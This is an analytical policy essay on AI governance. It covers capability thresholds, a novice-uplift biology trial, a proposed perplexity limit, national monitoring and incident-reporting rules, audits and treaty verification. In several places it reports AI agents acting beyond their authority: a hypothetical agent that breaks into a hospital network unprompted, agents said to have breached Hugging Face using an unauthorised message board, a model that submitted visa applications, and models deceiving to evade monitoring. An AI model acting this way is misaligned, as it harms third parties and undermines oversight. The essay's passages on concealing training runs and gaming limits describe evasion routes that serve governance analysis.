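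Training compute is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse with time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, points out that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Suppose the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year, an invented but plausible rate. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028, and by 2029 a developer could match it while staying below even the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, the leading companies keep buying more chips, so unremarkable commercial models also exceed the threshold. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that pose little danger and misses more of the dangerous ones.

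The Strategic Foresight Group wants states to review its threshold band as algorithms improve. But the threshold would have to fall to keep up, and it would soon cover universities and small firms. Governments would then have to choose between regulating them and letting dangerous models through.

States would also have to agree on which computing to count. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems or giving good answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that regulation would become more diffuse and complex once ability no longer came mainly from larger pretraining runs. It recommended more transparency and a search for new technical bottlenecks that regulators could watch. The warning has held up well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that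 OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 came out of pretraining at about the same level, yet o3 scored 149 on a scale of general capability and GPT-4o only 127. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of that difference, which a treaty that counted only pretraining would have missed.

### Testing whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon

A capability threshold applies a duty or a ban once a model has a specified ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large developers, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

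Showing that a model has the ability is harder. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to find harmless tasks that need similar skills. They also have to separate what the model contributes from what a determined person could learn from textbooks and videos. To do this, they usually give the same tasks to two groups of novices, let only one group use the model, and compare how many in each group succeed. They call the difference uplift.

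Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked four hours a day on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that is common in laboratories. They had no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

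The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

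Suppose two governments had agreed beforehand to restrict any model that doubles novices' success. On the trial's main measure, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A government that wanted to allow the models could correctly say that the trial had found no benefit, while one that wanted to restrict them could correctly say that it hadn't ruled out a doubling. A rule therefore has to specify who carries the burden of proof as well as what the limit is. These models would be restricted if developers had to show that they don't double novices' success, but allowed if regulators had to show that they do.

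A limit of three would have been easier to apply, because the whole interval falls below it. Hong and colleagues also pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the study's best evidence that the models helped a little, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

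The low completion rate was the trial's main weakness. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need around 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. A regulator seems unlikely to require an eight-week laboratory trial with 700 novices before every release.

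The trial also tested models that are now old. Participants started with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out before the trial had finished. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers were already replacing that generation of models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a huge leap in pretraining since then, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The trial is therefore not evidence that current models are safe. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. They left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder than the trial. But their participants were beginners at using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, so practised users might have got more out of the same systems.

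The trial does provide a method that two governments could both accept. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and hid the group assignments from the assessors. They also switched off the models' safety filters, so the result reflects the models' ability and not the strength of a company's safeguards. Two of the funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a seat on the advisory board, and a rival state would probably want to change that.

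Computer-based tests are much quicker than laboratory tests but can give very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which would easily exceed a twofold limit. The tasks were questions and coding problems and involved no laboratory work. A state that preferred a strict rule would therefore argue for the computer test, while a state with a large AI industry would argue for the laboratory test. Both could defend their choice on scientific grounds, so the agreement would have to specify which test to use.

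Even an agreed test can stop being useful. Companies justify a release partly by showing that a model falls below some level of ability, but once models get nearly everything right on a test, a high score no longer shows how far their ability extends. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved. That may work in mathematics, but it is much less attractive for pathogens, because a model that passed would have discovered something dangerous.

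### The proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a threshold based on general ability instead of a particular danger. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's figures. Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

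To measure perplexity, an engineer gives the model a text it hasn't seen and records the probability that it assigned to each token before the token appeared. *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* gives the formula:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

N is the number of tokens in the text, and P is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. The sum runs over the whole text. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Developers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss.

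Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2, using natural logarithms), though he says he doesn't know what they will be. Under his "common limits", developers would commit not to go below a certain perplexity, and to respect limits on other measurements, until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning. Altman and Brockman add that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

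But the proposal has no number yet. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair to a proposal meant to start a discussion, but the post doesn't commit anyone to a limit.

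Unlike the EU's limit on computing power, a perplexity limit wouldn't weaken as algorithms improve. If a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good model on a tenth of the chips, the FLOP count falls by 90% and the perplexity stays the same. Perplexity also doesn't top out as quickly as most tests do.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit, partly because it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. He also thought a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and leave them free to use the waiting time to improve their training methods.

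OpenAI's figures support the first of these objections. Mowshowitz reads them as showing that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may distort the comparison. If his reading is right, a limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. On that estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and companies would presumably put more effort into whatever it still allowed. Ivanov doubts, however, that the result carries over to closed models.

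Companies could also game a perplexity limit, though that problem is more manageable. Since the limit is a floor, a company would cheat by making its model look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. The first Z in the test text would have a probability of zero, making the perplexity infinite. Any competent auditor would catch that. To catch subtler tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. It would sometimes be unclear whether a company had cheated, for example if it had switched to a training method that didn't aim to predict the next token.

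Two companies that report honestly can also get different losses per token for equally good models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.70. If the other's splits it into 1,625, its loss per token is 0.56, and that company appears to have gone far past the limit. Testing both models on the same text and dividing total loss by the number of characters removes the discrepancy. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy, which is true once somebody has the authority to choose the text.

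A deeper problem is that perplexity doesn't measure any particular danger. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that it doesn't always identify the more accurate of two models, let alone the more dangerous one. A government couldn't use a perplexity limit to determine whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. The limit makes more sense for loss of control, where nobody can list in advance the abilities a test should look for, and slowing everything down may be the aim. Larsen and colleagues support it on those grounds, provided that a third party judges compliance. They warn, however, that unused advances in algorithms would accumulate under the limit and let a company that broke it catch up very quickly.

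For biological weapons, the most workable rule is probably to require developers to run an agreed capability test on any model above a low computing threshold, and to use the result to decide what happens next. The Strategic Foresight Group's band also combines computing power with demonstrated abilities, but it starts high enough that some dangerous models might never be tested.

### Who sets a threshold and who revises it

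Companies currently set most of the capability thresholds that matter, and US government policy is to let them. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Altman has presented perplexity as a way to carry out the accord's promise of common standards.

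Companies know their models best and can change a threshold within weeks, but they also have an interest in where it is set. A limit on pretraining would most hurt the company that leads in pretraining, while a limit on reinforcement learning would hurt a different one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a partial answer, which is to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company to monitor its figures, including the share of its research done by AI. Those evaluators could confirm the figures, but foreign governments would still have had no part in choosing the threshold.

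Washington and Beijing look unlikely to agree on a threshold soon. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal in early October, days after the accord with the companies. The two countries could still end up with similar thresholds, as they nearly have on computing power, but either could then change its own without asking the other.

If states wrote a threshold into a treaty, they would need a way to change it faster than they can amend a treaty. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the FLOP figure without a new law. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals lets its members tighten the limits on substances it already covers without a new round of ratification. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, and the change binds every member. Governments would find that harder to accept for AI, because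 the threshold would determine which of their companies could build which systems.

Requiring consensus for every revision would be worse, at least for a computing threshold. As algorithms improve, developers can build dangerous models with less computing power, so an unchanged threshold covers fewer of them. A state that wanted weak rules could therefore get them by blocking revisions. Negotiators could prevent this by making the threshold fall on a set schedule unless the members agreed to stop it.

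## How developers are monitored under national rules

A threshold determines which developers have extra duties, but no international body checks that they carry them out. The EU, California, China and South Korea have binding rules, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements.

Monitoring can mean testing a model before release, observing it during training and internal use, collecting reports of serious incidents, sending in outside auditors, or protecting employees who report concerns. Most governments use several of these methods. Governments differ much more in who receives the information and what the recipient can do with it than in the methods they use.

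| | Status in early December 2026 | Main recipient | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | European Commission's AI Office | Restricting or recalling a model; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
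| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration | Keeping a service off the market |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines | Ministry of Science and ICT | Ordering a company to stop or correct a violation; fines up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
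| US federal government | Voluntary | Several agencies and the White House | No power to block a release |

The two American state laws are similar. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning. It places its heaviest duties on developers with revenues above $500 million a year. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had already agreed with the legislature to bring it into line with California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, so earlier descriptions of the act may be out of date.

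### Testing before release

China's system is the closest to a licence. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion must first assess the chatbot's security and register it with the authorities. Under a national standard in force since November 2025, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of those it ought to refuse. But most of the risks in the standard concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and false information, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers.

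In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and must reduce the risks it finds. Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, which also requires them to send a report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The office doesn't approve models in advance, but it can demand documents, run its own tests and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

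California relies on public disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish a safety framework and follow it. No official reviews the model before release, but the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework or making a materially misleading statement about it. A company with $500 million in annual revenue can be fined at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of that revenue.

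South Korea requires developers above its computing threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to send the results to the ministry. The fine for breaching this broad duty is very small.

### The US offer of early access

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government access certain models before release. The order may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval.

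A developer that takes part first asks the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified set of tests. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before everyone else gets it.

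An earlier draft asked for 90 days. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the administration dropped a stricter version two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. Thirty days is enough for many computer-based tests but much too short for a trial like the eight-week laboratory study of novices by Hong and colleagues.

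The classified tests also measure only hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Since access is tied to a planned release, the framework might never apply to an internal model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI wanted the government to go further. According to The Decoder, the company argued that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety, and that the order was a foundation to build on. The Decoder suspected business interests as well as real concern, because compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. A foreign government might reasonably suspect the same of any American testing rule, which is one argument for agreeing on the tests internationally.

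### Training and internal use

Outsiders know least about what companies do with AI models before releasing them. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* records another session of the December 2025 Athens Roundtable, where 36 experts from 12 countries discussed how to detect and handle AI accidents. It points out that companies use their most capable models internally before release, that dangerous behaviour often first appears during this internal use, and that companies did not have to document that use for outsiders.

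California's law, which took effect a few weeks later, partly fills that gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The office keeps the summaries confidential. The act gives it no right to test the models or enter the developer's premises, so it has little means of checking the developer's conclusions.

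The European Commission may hear about a model before training ends, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the computing threshold. It is less clear what the Commission may then do about an unreleased model, because the Act has an exemption for research and testing. China's generative AI measures don't apply to models that a company keeps from the public.

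Developers mostly monitor themselves during training. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one developer's internal monitoring that a government receiving only summaries would probably have missed.

### One incident under three reporting rules

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a Californian developer discovers that one of its AI agents broke into a Spanish hospital's network over the weekend without being told to. The agent runs on the developer's best model, which is on sale in Europe and New York. The attack is over, but the hospital turned ambulances away for six hours, and a patient died on the longer journey.

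| | What makes this reportable | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under the code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days: Saturday 6 March | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | A death to which the incident led directly or indirectly | 10 days: Thursday 11 March | The same |
| New York | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | 72 hours: 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March | Department of Financial Services |
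| California | The same | 15 days: Tuesday 16 March | Office of Emergency Services |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports the 72-hour limit, which the amendments kept. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Wikiwand's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* confirms this for New York. If the hospital's computers were still down on Monday morning, the developer would have to alert an authority by Tuesday. In California, that authority could be the police or another public safety agency with jurisdiction.

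The deadlines are easier to apply than the rules on which incidents must be reported. The developer's lawyers would probably first dispute the meaning of "control", which California's act doesn't define. They could argue that the company never lost control of the model, since it ran on the company's own servers and an engineer could have switched it off at any moment. If that argument succeeded, the developer might still have to report harm from a "catastrophic risk". But the act defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One death would be hard to fit within that definition, so the developer could end up reporting the death to EU regulators but not to California's.

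The developer might also dispute what caused the death. The EU's definition includes incidents that led to a death indirectly, and a diverted ambulance seems a clear case. California's act requires the loss of control to have caused the death, without adding "indirectly".

If the patient survives unharmed, the breach may still be reportable in the EU, depending on how serious it was. In California and New York the duty largely disappears. Even without injury, though, a developer there must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified, since the agents used an unauthorised message board but some of them also discussed the plan openly in their reasoning text.

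Even within California's act, the definition of a critical safety incident varies. Under the reporting rules, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the whistleblower rules, damage to property is enough. A theft that led only to enormous financial losses would therefore count under the whistleblower rules but not under the reporting rules.

China instead requires the operator of the affected network to report a sufficiently serious incident. Under cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025, the operator usually has four hours to do so, or one hour if the network is critical infrastructure. If the hospital were in Shanghai, it would have to make the report itself. Under the generative AI measures, the AI developer must separately act on and report illegal content and users who break the law, but an agent that attacks somebody unprompted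 fits neither category well. South Korea's act requires large developers to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, but sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting a particular incident.

### Why the definitions clash

These differences follow from disagreements about what incident reports are for. The Future Society distinguishes definitions that require proven damage from those that also include near misses and hazards. A regulator that wants to hold someone responsible can reasonably wait for damage, but one that wants to prevent the next accident can learn as much from a near miss as from a death, and near misses will be much more common.

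Governments also differ on whether misuse counts as a reportable incident. If a criminal uses a model to clone a voice and steal someone's savings, the model has worked as its developer designed it. A regulator that counts harm would include the theft, but one that counts only malfunctions would not. Some participants in the Athens session also wanted to count diffuse effects such as rapid job losses. Developers would probably struggle to report these within 72 hours, because there is no clear event from which to start counting.

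The Future Society recommends broad definitions of incidents, with duties that rise with severity. Companies would have to report severe incidents and could report near misses voluntarily. This would be a reasonable basis for an international reporting form. States could keep their own deadlines and fines as long as they all recorded the same facts, and they could use the common reporting framework that already exists at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The weakness is that companies have good reasons not to report near misses voluntarily, because disclosure invites lawsuits, bad publicity and regulatory scrutiny, as the participants pointed out.

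A common form would not fix two other problems. California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's from when the developer identifies it. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report, and a company that never notices an incident does not have to report it. OpenAI's alarm went off eight days after its agents had begun running commands on Hugging Face's servers, so even New York's deadline might have started only then.

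The reports also stay within the country or bloc where they are filed. California may pass them to its legislature, governor and state agencies and to the US federal government, but foreign governments aren't on the list. The public gets an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. In the invented case, Spain would depend on the AI Office to learn what had happened to its own hospital. If the hospital were in Brazil, none of the three regimes would require anyone to tell the Brazilian government.

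At the federal level, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, told companies in October 2026 to report and immediately fix any "rogue behavior" by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces this instruction to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. On its face, that incident caused no death or injury and would not have been reportable under California's harm-based categories. The federal request is therefore broader than the state's legal duty, but no statute backs it.

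*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. If the system works, companies may want to use it in place of reporting to California and New York. According to Davis Polk, California can accept federal standards that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and New York's new office can approve federal alternatives.

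### Outside audit and the Joint Commitment

Unlike a test, an audit examines the company as well as the model. An auditor can ask whether the monitoring system was switched on, who read its alerts and whether managers acted on them. These were the weak points in OpenAI's account of the summer, and a test of the model alone would have missed them.

None of the American laws requires such an audit. California's developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but they don't have to hire any. New York's original bill included a third-party review of the developer's safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU's code comes closer, because its signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper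 search finds no suitable evaluator. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but signed the White House's alternative.

That alternative is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a September 2026 accord between President Trump and six companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, though the White House now lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Each signatory promised controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team with enough authority to oversee them, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress.

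The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the task force agreed on some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have held its board committee's first review.

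There is a decent case for voluntary monitoring. It can start quickly, since the companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, whereas New York's act takes effect more than a year after Hochul signed it. Trump also argued that frontier models are so complex that they are very hard for an outsider to examine. If he is right, an auditor with the company's cooperation may learn more than an inspector without it. A voluntary scheme can also be a trial run for a compulsory one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that it leaves room for federal legislation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for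 self-regulation but notes that other questions remain open.

But if outsiders can't understand these models without the company's help, the public also can't tell a good audit from a bad one. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. A company that does this can also disregard an auditor whose findings have no legal force.

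The timetable also sets no date for the auditors to finish. They are due a month before the minimum standards, so they will start without settled standards to audit against, and each company will have its own. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Two auditors could easily disagree about what a company should have expected.

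Monitoring would improve if audits followed a common standard that the companies didn't write and the results went to a government. Foreign governments would be especially interested in this, because they have even less access to the companies than Washington does. Until such a standard exists, they have to rely on auditors the developers choose.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees are sometimes the only people who know that a company has ignored a warning. In California, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of SB 53, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who used it every month,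 and report to directors each quarter, excluding any director accused in the complaint.

If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This strong protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the agents' message board would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The rule also doesn't protect disclosures to foreign regulators.

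The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and its protection extends to contractors and former staff. The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting tool that anyone can use. A researcher in San Francisco could use it, but European employment law would offer little help if the company found out and fired them. China's generative AI measures give users a right to complain to the authorities but contain nothing specific on employees. The Joint Commitment's four promises don't cover whistleblowers.

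This may be among the easier gaps for international rules to close, because states wouldn't need to share any secrets to agree that an employee who reports a grave danger to another member's regulator should keep their job. Governments would probably insist on an exception for classified work, which could become large because so much frontier AI is now useful for hacking.

### The network of national AI institutes

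Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Kenya and four other founding members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to connect them. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In joint exercises, several institutes have tested the same models in different languages and compared their methods and results.

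That work matters for thresholds because the network is the main place where governments can find out why they got different results from the same model. The Future Society also wants the network to help standards bodies develop incident reports that work across borders. It seems well suited to this, since the task is technical and wouldn't require any member to give up authority.

According to The Future Society, governments designed their AI safety institutes to give technical support rather than to act as inspectorates, and companies let the institutes test models before release partly because the institutes can't punish anyone. Regulators that can impose fines often lack the expertise to interpret the information they receive, and there are few formal channels between them and the institutes. Giving the institutes enforcement powers might end companies' voluntary cooperation. It would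 be better for an institute to run the tests and pass the results to a separate regulator, although companies would soon realize this and might still withdraw access.

The network's value also depends on its members' independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Other members might then wonder whether an American test result reflected the model or the administration's view of its developer. China did not join at the launch, and without it the members can agree on how to measure a model but can't settle how the United States and China would accept each other's measurements.

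## How states could check each other's compliance

The AI institutes can compare test results because their governments are mostly on friendly terms and the companies give them access. A Chinese official checking an American developer would have neither advantage. The official couldn't fine the company or search its offices, would have to allow for the possibility of deliberate deception, and would look like a spy. Researchers call the state that must show its compliance the prover and the state that needs convincing the verifier, and in a treaty between the United States and China, each country would have both roles.

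The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Rival states still need to test each other's reports. But they can't ask for full access to a model, because its weights are what a rival would most like to steal. The side being checked has to give convincing evidence about the model without handing it over.

Governments met the same difficulty with nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so checking required on-site inspections, which could also be used for spying. In early 1963, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not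 cover underground tests.

Daley considers a modest AI treaty in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing power. Both could keep developing AI without being surprised by the other. They might accept this if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, but a country that expected its own lead to become permanent would have no reason to declare its runs.

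Under any treaty of this sort, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the verifier has four questions to answer:

- Did the prover do the computing it declared, in the way it declared?
- Did that computing obey the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else?
- Does the prover have other data centres or chips that it hasn't declared?

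A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever question the verifier is worst at answering, so good methods for three of the four questions help little if the verifier has no good method for the fourth.

### Why a large training run is hard to hide

If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, close to most of the computing thresholds, takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

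A chip-day is one chip working for one day. A developer can use more chips for less time, or fewer for longer, but the total number of chip-days stays the same.

| Chips | Time needed | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100 megawatts |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 30 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 10 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1 megawatt |

The power figures are based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts. At $30,000 a chip, the price Baker and colleagues use, 30,000 chips cost $900 million, not counting the building.

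The electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment makes the building easy to spot. A site with 10,000 chips may cover only about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large water chillers or an array of cooling towers. Few ordinary buildings of that size have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that sorted satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. At 1 megawatt the cooling units look like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

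As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips, so their training runs become harder to detect. If they can reach the same ability with 10²⁵ operations, 3,000 chips drawing 3 megawatts can finish the training in the same 96 days.

A developer could also split the training run across several sites. Thirty sites with 1,000 chips each would have 30,000 chips in total, and each site might look like a hotel from above. The sites would have to exchange a lot of data, which slows training. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think facilities with about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and that a state breaking a treaty would probably use this method.

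Post-training, which improves a model after pretraining, can be smaller still. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, it would forbid post-training above 10²³ operations. A run of that size takes about 2,900 chip-days, so 100 chips in a container could finish it in a month. The leading companies use far more computation than this for reinforcement learning, but a state that already has a good pretrained model might need only a small run to add one dangerous skill.

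### Finding the chips

Some methods of verification are decades old, while others exist only as prototypes.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Intrusiveness | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Contradictions with other evidence | Consistent omissions | Low for sites, high for models and data | Yes, but not under an AI treaty |
| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips at a known site | What the chips computed; unknown sites | High | Yes |
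| Satellite and energy data | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites | Low for satellites, higher for utility records | Yes |
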